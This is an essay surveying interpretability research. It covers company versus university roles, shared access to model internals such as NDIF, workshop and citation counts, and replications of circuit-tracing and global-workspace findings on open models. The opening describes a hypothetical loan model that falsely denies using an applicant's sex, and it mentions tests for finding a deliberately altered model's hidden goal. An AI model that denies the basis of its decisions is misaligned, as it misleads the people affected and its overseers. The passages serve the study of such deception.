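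Some questions matter more to the public than to any developer. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gave the example of an AI system that rejects a woman's loan application. She asks whether her sex was the reason, and the model replies that it doesn't know her sex. The reply is weak evidence, because developers train models not to show bias in what they write, so a model that had used her sex would probably say the same thing.

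Looking inside the model could settle the matter in two steps. A researcher first trains a simple probe to find out whether the activations contain the applicant's sex. Bau described work by Yida Chen, with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of Harvard, in which such probes predicted a user's sex, age, education and income fairly accurately. The researcher then changes the part of the activations that represents the applicant's sex, leaves the rest of the application alone, and sees whether the decision changes. If it does, the model uses the applicant's sex and its denial was false. A regulator or a consumer group would want to know the answer, but the lender and the developer may prefer not to ask.

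Other questions have no practical use that anyone can name. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to the pragmatic turn of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, defends these questions with the story of Galileo's telescope. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass, and the next year Galileo built his own. He soon improved its magnification from 3 times to 20, and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. The senators saw the military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no military purpose, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

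A reader objected that Galileo had worked for years on the great questions of his day, so his work was hardly idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the text. He wants researchers to pursue large questions like what thinking, belief and meaning are. Until recently, the human mind was the only example of rational thought available to study. A neural network is a second example, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation.

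Bau divides his lab's work into three kinds. The first is adversarial and aims at something like a lie detector for AI. The second aims to help people understand what AI systems have learned, so that human knowledge does not decline as the systems learn more. The third is the pure science that he defends with the story of Galileo. Bau considers the second kind the most important and says the field does too little of it. Not all of it has a commercial use. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* also gives it a political purpose, calling for a culture in which people have the right and the responsibility to control AI, and expect to do so.

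The companies have a good reply to this part of the case. Schut's study of AlphaZero and the chess grandmasters, which Bau recommends as an example of teaching people what an AI system has learned, came out of Google DeepMind. Smith and his co-authors, who are pragmatic researchers at the same company, also make room for exploratory projects, provided the researchers check their progress against a "proxy task", a concrete test such as finding the hidden goal of a deliberately altered model. Research for which nobody can yet think of a test remains in dispute. Universities have long paid for such research, which a company in a hurry probably will not fund.

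A more serious objection is that independence helps little without access to the right model. A university group free of commercial pressure may still be studying a network that differs in important ways from the one a bank or a government uses. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers had dropped some projects for lack of access, including some on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. Independent researchers also have their own interests. Funders and job markets influence what they study, as Saphra and Wiegreffe showed with the spread of the word "mechanistic".

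A conflict of interest also does not show that a result is wrong. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the automated scores from their random-network control, even though those scores were unfavourable to their method. Outsiders can also check discoveries they did not make, as regulators do when they examine data from drug companies' tests of their own products. The case for independent research is strongest as a case for such outside checks, and on this point Amodei's comparison with a test set supports the other side, because schools do not usually let the teacher who prepared the class write and mark the final examination.

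If this view is right, independent researchers who repeat company experiments should find smaller or less tidy effects than the companies reported. Company papers should include unflattering results less often than university papers on the same methods, and topics with no foreseeable product use should lose researchers as people move into industry. The argument from conflict of interest would be much weaker if replications mostly confirmed the company results, or if company teams kept publishing plenty of unflattering results and basic science. Outside researchers would still be needed in that case, because nobody could know that the results held up unless someone checked them.

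### The case for access without possession

A researcher choosing between a university and a company may have to give up either relevance or independence. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that nobody should have to make that choice. He accepts that frontier research has become too large for any single university. He proposes a shared "research commons" with computing power on the scale of the leading companies, access to the best models, and money from governments and charities. Companies would also have to contribute.

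The access view applies this idea to the models themselves. Bucknall and Trager call its principle "minimally sufficient access", meaning that outsiders should get as much access as their research needs and no more. They take the idea of structured access from Shevlane, who defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, set up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls should stop the user from doing harm with the system and from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying it. Someone testing the loan model, for example, needs to read and change its activations but doesn't need her own copy of its weights.

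David Bau holds this view alongside his defence of curiosity. In *The Right Kind of Openness for AI* (2024), he called for a "middle path" between open and closed models. A few months later, in the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), he argued that closed models concentrate knowledge in a few companies, so society may be badly prepared for new kinds of problem. He objected to open models because nobody can recall them. After Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to withdraw the copies.

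His alternative is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large models on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, the programming library used in the example with three neurons in Llama, and sends it to NDIF. The service carries out the researcher's instructions between the steps of the model's calculation and returns the results. The NSF, the US government's main funder of basic science, pays for NDIF to do this with open-weight models. Bau sees a later stage in which companies would make their closed models available through the same kind of interface.

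Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) put the idea to the US government in March 2025, in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. A developer could keep a model's weights and training methods secret while letting outsiders examine its calculations. Bau and colleagues compare this to the web, where the program on a server stays secret but anyone can read and analyse the pages it sends out. That access allowed other companies to organise the web's contents and build businesses on them. They also warn that closed American models were driving researchers abroad. OpenAI had been first with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but people who wanted to study the internals of such a model were using DeepSeek R1, from China, because OpenAI offered no access.

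That document is advocacy by four people who had something to gain. It recommends lasting public funding for NDIF, which Bau directs, and for the kind of research that the other three do at Goodfire, the non-profit Transluce and MIT. The camps are also less sharply divided than the document's tone suggests. In his essay, Amodei thanks one of the four, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, for comments.

A company's obvious worry is that someone will steal its model. Bau answers that a host can limit how much data leaves the service. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the host limited downloads to 100 kilobytes a second across all users, copying the model would take more than seven months, even if users downloaded nothing else, and an attentive host would notice. Most experiments need to send back very little data; the loan test, for example, returns only a pair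 of decisions.

But the same limit makes outsiders more dependent on the host. Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from 512 neurons. At two bytes a number, that comes to about eight terabytes, four times as much as the whole trillion-weight model, even though the model they studied had only one layer. Nobody could download this much under such a limit, so researchers would have to train their autoencoders on the host's computers. Bau and colleagues accept this and say that such a system must also provide computing power. How much researchers could do with access to a model would then depend on the computing time provided with it.

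Much therefore depends on what counts as fair terms. Bau and colleagues ask for stable rules and a neutral structure. Bau wants some of the hosts to be disinterested third parties, because developers who adapt a model are reluctant to give their data and ideas to a company that may compete with them. Bucknall and Trager would reserve fuller access for researchers the provider trusts enough, working on projects that are relevant enough. This is a sensible security measure, but if the company decides who is trustworthy and what is relevant, it can turn away the studies it least wants done.

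Their proposal also has a gap, because its core features don't include activations, which most interpretability methods depend on. The features they recommend are information about the model, token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models. They expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable methods for evaluating models, but outsiders would need that access to develop the methods.

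The best objection to the access view is that it relies on the goodwill of companies. Each would take on a security risk and pay to run other people's experiments, and might get bad publicity in return. Bau suggests that closed-model developers would benefit because customers would invest more in products built on models they can inspect and control. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it in the memo. Even if outsiders had generous access to a finished model, only the company could retrain it, so Amodei's cycle of scanning and treatment would still need its cooperation.

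For the access view to succeed, at least some companies must give outside researchers real access to the internals of their leading models. Those researchers must then find things that company teams missed or did not report, and publish them even if the company objects. Theft of model weights through this access would be damaging evidence against the view, as would terms that let companies veto projects or papers. If companies refused to take part for a long time, that would not refute the principle, but it would show that the law needs to require access.

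### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a society should spend on curiosity-driven research when time is short. Evidence cannot settle that, but it can help answer five other questions.

1. How much of the field has moved into companies? If most interpretability research still takes place elsewhere, defenders of the universities have less to fear than the fame of the company teams suggests, and their complaint narrows to the study of the strongest models.

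2. Do findings on open-weight models hold for closed ones? If they do, universities can already study most of what matters, and both the company view and the access view become less pressing. If they do not, independent researchers without access are at a serious disadvantage.

3. What does the work cost in computing power and engineering? High costs favour the companies. They would also mean that opening up the models is not enough, because outsiders would need money and machines as well.

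4. What do companies publish, and what do they hold back? Full and prompt publication would answer many of the worries about conflicts of interest. It would not allow anyone to repeat an experiment on a closed model, so the case for access would remain.

5. Who decides what the field works on? If university researchers mostly take up problems and methods that company teams made popular, moving the work back to universities would change who employs the researchers more than it changed what they study.

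## How much of the field actually moved

The claim that interpretability has moved into AI companies can mean that the companies employ most of the researchers, publish most of the papers, get most of the citations, or control access to the models most worth studying. One of these can be true without the others, since universities could write nearly every paper while only company staff could examine the internals of the strongest models. No complete count of interpretability researchers or papers by employer seems to exist, so any answer has to rely on partial counts.

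### Growth at one workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met three times, always at a major machine-learning conference. It received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. More than 600 people attended the 2025 meeting, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third meeting.

Submissions grew more than fivefold in two years, but the number of researchers probably grew by less. Papers with a single author rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of submissions from people who were first author of more than one rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six.

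AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper. The organisers ran every submission through a detector of machine-written text, which flagged more text in 2026 than in earlier years. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. The detector measures only style, so it cannot distinguish a machine-produced paper from one whose author used a machine to improve the English. But over 90% of the papers the organisers chose as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged, which suggests that machine writing added more weak papers than strong ones.

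Even without the single-author papers, submissions rose from about 130 to about 600. Major AI conferences have also grown very fast, so part of this increase reflects the growth of AI research in general. The submission counts are good evidence that interest in mechanistic interpretability has grown, but the organisers did not break them down by employer, so they don't show whether the new authors work at companies or universities.

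### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The workshop's figures also depend on which researchers consider their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the term, and the table shows how the same university study would be classified under each.

| Sense | What it includes | Would a university study that only trains probes count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network | No, because a probe alone does not show cause |
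| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by the community that grew up around Olah's teams | Only if its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that would require work to trace a complete causal path from a model's input to its output. Few people have adopted this definition, which would exclude Anthropic's work on induction heads because those heads are only one part of such a path.

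The narrow cultural sense describes a paper's authors rather than its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply it by asking whether the lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic community and the AI safety circles around it or through the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. This can give odd results. A popular guide that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022 classed activation patching as mechanistic but the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, remarked in 2024 that the difference seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

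University researchers had good reasons to adopt the word "mechanistic" anyway. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who called the same research "analysis of neural language models" might have attracted fewer of them. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that researchers used the label to show that they were taking part in discussions with the newer community, which by then accounted for much of the field's growth.

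This relabelling can look like growth or migration. Suppose university groups publish 20 papers a year on probing and call them NLP interpretability, while company teams publish 10 on circuits and call them mechanistic. The next year nobody changes employer and each group publishes as many papers as before on the same subjects, 30 in total, but the university groups now call half of theirs mechanistic instead. A search for "mechanistic" now returns 20 papers rather than 10, so the field seems to have doubled and the companies' share seems to have fallen from all of it to half. A search for "NLP interpretability" returns 10 papers rather than 20, and someone who sees that drop may conclude that researchers have left for the companies.

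Some of the workshop's growth may come from existing researchers who now label their work interpretability. They are unlikely to account for most of it, given how many newcomers the field has attracted, but the submission figures alone cannot be used to distinguish the two groups.

### Papers

One way around the problem of labels is to sort papers by what they do. Calderon and Reichart (2024) retrieved 14,676 papers for *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* from an academic search engine, using queries such as "NLP interpretability". They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping only papers that applied, proposed or discussed an interpretability method for text. This left 2,009 papers from about a decade, which the model sorted by research field, year and type of method. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found that 96% were relevant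 and that the model had identified each property correctly more than 90% of the time.

The number of papers doubled after large language models arrived. Within language research, mechanistic interpretability made up only about 12% of the papers, and probing about the same. The largest group, feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Over the same years, papers in which a model explains its answer in words rose from about 10% to about 25%.

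By this count, which defines interpretability broadly, the strand that the companies lead is a small part of the research. Many papers in the other groups study only a model's inputs and outputs. Among papers that study a model's internals, mechanistic work and probing are about equally common, so the companies' specialty is a much larger share of the research that needs white-box access. In 2023 and 2024, mechanistic work was also more common among language papers that used a large language model (15.2%) than among those that did not (10.6%).

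Calderon and Reichart's survey sorted papers by research field, not by employer, so its count doesn't directly show the companies' share. It also relied on an academic search engine, which misses much of what the mechanistic community wrote before mid-2023, when most of that work appeared on blogs and forums. Company research is easy to miss for the same reason. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that OpenAlex, a large open database of research, contains no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect them from the company's website. In May 2026 Anthropic listed 35 interpretability posts on its research pages, and its interpretability team also has a separate site.

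The nearest thing to a count by company covers an earlier period. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an employer. Of the 80 papers they found, 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category. Elsewhere they give the total as 17 and credit Anthropic with 12 of them, so Anthropic wrote between 60% and 75% of these papers, whichever total is right. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's own values and history more than a general commercial incentive.

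Nineteen papers in two and a half years is not many. If the companies had sent all 19 to the 2024 workshop, the papers would have made up about 13% of its submissions. The comparison is rough, because the survey's search would have missed some interpretability papers and a workshop submission can be much less substantial than a finished paper. Still, the true count would have to be several times higher for the three companies to have written most of the field's papers.

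Joint papers are also hard to count. Suppose a paper's first four authors are at a university and the fifth is at Google DeepMind. It is a company paper if one company author is enough, but a university paper if the first author's affiliation decides. If each author counts equally, one-fifth of it belongs to the company.

The choice makes a large difference in practice. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers language research in general.

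In that count, 27.65% of the papers had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% had industry authors alone, so about nine in ten industry papers were joint work. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examined two leading AI conferences, found that the first authors on such papers are mostly academics. Neither study covers interpretability specifically. But if interpretability follows the same pattern, counting papers by first author will make the companies look much less important than counting every paper with a company author.

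### Citations

The companies are further ahead in citations. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities known for AI research. They counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided credit for each paper equally among its authors.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
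| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford alone | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies but received about a third fewer citations. Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, received more than half of the companies' citations. Anthropic received less than half as many citations as Stanford, but from far fewer papers. In research on safety and reliability, which includes interpretability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

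These figures probably understate OpenAI's lead, because the data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. But the comparison favors companies over universities, because it includes most of the leading American AI companies and only six of the world's universities. It therefore does not show the companies' share of all citations. It also has no separate figure for interpretability.

Citations are an imperfect measure of who did the important work. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later apply and refine. A paper about a famous product may also get more citations than an equally good paper about a small open model. Even so, readers who follow citations will come across company work much more often than they would expect from the number of company papers, which may be why the field seems to have moved further than it has.

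### Where the people work

Headcount is the hardest of the four to measure. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Its estimates for 14 lines of research on the insides of models, including these two, add up to between 384 and 934 people. The true total is probably lower, because the same names recur under several headings. The review's compilers are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

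The estimate has no separate headcount for any company, and the companies reveal little about the size of their teams. Anthropic wrote in a job advertisement that it was "actively growing" its interpretability team but did not mention the team's size. Eight people signed the December 2025 announcement from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, though some of them worked alongside the team and other members may not have signed. If each of the three companies employed a few dozen interpretability researchers, those researchers could make up anything from a small minority to a substantial share of a field this size.

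Individual careers show some movement that is not visible in these totals. Aryaman Arora was a doctoral student at Stanford and worked part-time at Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. In a notice titled *Recruiting*, he invited students to help him use interpretability to improve language models at every stage of training. In October 2026 he moved to Anthropic. A university can lose more than one researcher in a move like this, because advanced doctoral students often guide younger ones.

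Other researchers stay outside the companies. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the history of the word "mechanistic", left a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute for an assistant professorship at Boston University. Her co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, listed the University of Washington and Ai2, a non-profit research institute, as her employers on that paper. Strauss and colleagues note that AI researchers constantly move between universities and companies, but they give no figures for either direction. Without such figures, a handful of well-known departures cannot show that universities are losing researchers faster than they replace them.

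Pay is an obvious reason to leave academia. In the newsletter issue *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), Celia Ford reported that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000. An economist in an entry-level research job at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Ford thinks access may be an even stronger attraction, because outsiders cannot see how the companies build their systems or make decisions. Her examples are economists and philosophers, but access should matter even more to interpretability researchers.

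Training programmes make it harder to separate company researchers from the rest of the field. Nanda has supervised about 50 former scholars in the MATS training programme, according to its profile page, *Neel Nanda*. Unless his team at Google DeepMind is far larger than its list of signatories, most of them must work elsewhere. A company researcher has therefore helped to train people for the whole field, including universities and non-profits. The Anthropic Fellows Program also brings in outsiders, such as Kola Ayonrinde, so a count of company researchers would depend on whether it included the fellows.

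Start-ups such as Leap Laboratories and Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata now works, are a third destination for people leaving academic research or a frontier company. These firms are commercial but do not train leading models of their own. Someone worried about commercial pressure would therefore count their researchers with those at the frontier companies, while someone worried about access might count them as outsiders unless a developer gives them access, as OpenAI has agreed to do for Goodfire.

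An acquisition can also turn start-up researchers into frontier-company employees all at once. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire in 2026, for example, Goodfire's interpretability researchers would have joined a frontier company without applying for jobs there.

### Access to the models

Access to the internals of frontier models is far more concentrated in AI companies than interpretability researchers or papers are. A university that hires more researchers still cannot give them the activations of a closed model, and few universities could train a comparable model themselves.

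The companies also hold information that would help explain what researchers find inside a model. Strauss and colleagues list records of how people use the model, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and internal test results. An outsider who found a feature linked to flattery, for example, might want to know whether the company had trained the model on flattering replies and whether the feature was active in real conversations, which an employee could at least ask about.

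The companies' control over their own models does not shrink as the field grows. If a thousand more students took up interpretability next year, the companies would have a smaller share of the researchers and probably of the papers, but most of the new students would have to work on open-weight models.

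## Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

Company researchers can examine their employer's closed models as well as open-weight ones, but a university group that finds something in Llama or Qwen needs someone at Anthropic or Google to check whether it also holds for Claude or Gemini.

When a company reports a discovery in a closed model, outsiders with enough computing power can look for it in an open one. The results are only indirect evidence on what universities most need to know, which is whether findings on open models hold for closed ones. If outsiders keep finding in open models what was first discovered in Claude, that is some reason to expect findings to transfer in the other direction too. Failures are harder to interpret, because the open model may lack the mechanism, the outsiders' tools may be worse, or the original claim may be wrong.

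### The models that researchers choose

Outsiders study weaker models partly for reasons other than lack of access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research. They then looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school, university and professional subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%. If a model had no published score, they estimated one from similar models.

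Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40%. Much stronger open models existed by then, but only a few papers used one that scores 70% or more.

Anyone could have downloaded the stronger models, so secrecy cannot explain this gap. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering may partly explain it. A laboratory with high-end processors can study models with up to about 70 billion weights, but it has to spread a much larger model over several machines and write code that works with all of them. Fiotto-Kaufman's team had an interest in finding this obstacle, because they built NNsight and its hosting service to remove it.

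Many researchers also choose small models because they are easier to understand. Nanda, for example, did not need a large model to work out how a network does clock arithmetic. The survey cannot distinguish researchers who preferred a small model from those who wanted a larger one but couldn't run it. It relies on a single review from 2024, so the share may have changed a good deal since.

### How far open models lag behind

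The best open models are much closer to the closed ones than the survey might suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

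"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the index from many random resamples of the test results, and the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of them. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, which used data up to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index doesn't include them. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

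Even seven months is a short time for a research field. The two closed-model findings discussed below come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scores 127.6 on Epoch's index, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 147.2. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. By then outsiders could study an open model at least as capable as either Claude model by this measure.

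But the index measures only what models can do. Interpretability researchers want to know how models reach their answers, and two models with the same score may do so in different ways. Most attempts to reproduce the two findings also used models far smaller than Kimi K2.6.

### Circuit tracing and the planned rhyme

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published circuit tracing, a method for diagramming the steps between a particular prompt and a model's answer, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first build a replacement model. *WASD* (2026) describes this as a model in which easily interpreted components imitate parts of the original. The components are cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A cross-layer transcoder reads activations at one layer and predicts what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will compute, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs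 the activations it reads.

The researchers then run a prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they take for that prompt, a step that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also describes. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature u to feature v is

c(u→v) = a(u) × w(u→v)

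where a(u) is how active feature u is and w(u→v) is the strength of the connection. Take the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and suppose the Texas feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.8 to the Austin feature. It contributes 4. If the feature for capitals contributes another 3, the Austin feature receives 7 from the two of them. Drawing every feature as a point and every contribution as an arrow gives what the researchers call an attribution graph.

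The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, lists three things Anthropic traced in Haiku this way: hidden multi-step reasoning, circuits that handle several languages, and planning in poetry. In the poetry case, features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written a word of the next line. A model could also rhyme without planning, by writing most of a line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

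Others soon had the method working on open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint set of replications and extensions. Lin (2025) announced the work in *The Residual Stream*, along with free software and ready-made transcoders. Several of the researchers had helped invent the method, so the others were more likely to apply it correctly, but the exercise was not an independent check.

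The poetry finding has been harder to reproduce. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic looked for planning in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They counted a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the text before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a".

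The researchers found such plans, and larger models planned better. The models that planned had a feature for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and those with 4 billion and 8 billion weights had the beginnings of this mechanism. Rhyming couplets were harder: the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

*What's the plan?* (2026) compared two open models of about the same size. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a plan for the rhyme would be useful, but not at the break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. The researchers could also use this feature to make the model produce the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for the same family of words, but it is not active at the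 line break.

The contrast may come from the models or from the two autoencoders, which belonged to different dictionaries. If it comes from the models, findings can fail to transfer even between two open models of similar size, and a failure to transfer between an open model and a closed one would need no special explanation.

The least favourable results come from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested the poetry finding in seven set-ups, with 8,640 lines composed by open models. It reproduced one part of the original finding, that adding a feature for a rhyme word has an effect concentrated at a single position in the text. This was true in all seven set-ups and in all 247 test pairs where the researchers could detect an effect. However, any change to the activations has the most influence at that position, and the effect was large enough to matter for the model's behaviour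 in only two set-ups.

The researchers found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. Changing the activations there could almost completely determine the next token, but the effect faded before the end of the line. The transcoders might have missed a plan, so the researchers also used a form of activation patching that needs no features or transcoders, and again found no plan at the line break.

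The size of the models could explain this. *Planning or Improvisation?* puts Haiku at 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models tested in the paper, although Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Hanna and Ameisen's results fit this explanation, because planning was stronger in larger Qwen models. But in one model family in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the effect did not increase steadily with size among the smallest models.

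The finding has not yet been confirmed in full outside Claude. Nobody has refuted it either, because a small model's failure to plan is weak evidence about a large one. A much better test would use an open model at least as capable as Haiku, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose weights were released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index, compared with 127.6 for Haiku and 119.5 for Gemma 2 9B.

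### The global workspace

The second finding comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of concepts in a form that many parts of the network can use, and that it relies on them to reason and to report what it is thinking about. They named the idea after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" in the brain, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

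Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. To build it, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter those at the last layer, for the same token and for all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts:

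J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ at or after t

scores = W_U · norm(J h)

h(t) is the list of activations at the chosen layer for token t, and h_final(t′) is the list at the last layer for token t′. The model's matrix W_U converts last-layer activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is a rescaling that the model always applies before W_U. The averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendencies. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the activations at every layer as if they were in the last layer's format. This works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones.

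When Sonnet is given a prompt for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", Sonnet answered 6 instead of 8, so the model was using the concept to calculate its answer.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Sonnet named Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The swap affected Sonnet's deliberate use of the fact that the passage was in Spanish, but not its routine use of that fact.

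The results are less consistent over many prompts. *J-Space* reports that swapping one country for another produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and they believe it captures the workspace incompletely.

Outsiders could begin testing this finding almost at once because Anthropic released code and a demonstration on open models with the paper. Nanda at Google DeepMind ran the fullest test with two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Anthropic had sent them an advance draft. Nanda describes their results in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited from neuroscientists, philosophers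 and interpretability researchers.

The three fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 27 billion weights, using 25 short texts.

| What they tested | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| The layers fall into distinct bands | Similar bands, less clean than in Claude |
| The model can hold a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
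| Concepts shared across languages | Reproduced, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising misspelled words | Reproduced |
| Associations between concepts | Low score, which Nanda blames on a test that allowed one right answer |
| Facts that take two steps | Weak, and open to another explanation |
| Rhyme and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold in Qwen. This is a reasonable but generous reading of the table, because the Qwen result is ambiguous for two-step facts, which are a central case. One example is the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first works out "France" and then "Paris", swapping "France" for another country in the middle layers should change the answer more effectively than swapping "Paris". It did in Claude, but in Qwen swapping the answer worked better every time.

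Qwen may therefore have no separate "France" step in these examples. It could combine general French associations with the concept of a capital city to reach Paris directly. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, since his team could use only facts that Qwen could work out without writing out its reasoning. He also thinks the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may come from his team's mistakes or from using a weaker model. All of these explanations are plausible but untested.

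The replication also led to a new finding, because Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. The J-lens showed tokens meaning "what does this mean" where the text was ambiguous, such as at a line break that suggested a sentence was really part of a song. Changing these tokens seemed to affect how well the model resolved the ambiguity. Nanda calls this preliminary. He suspects that models trained mainly on English have the same concepts, but no single token through which the lens could show them. If so, researchers have learned something about models in general from an open model that they would have been less likely to notice in Claude.

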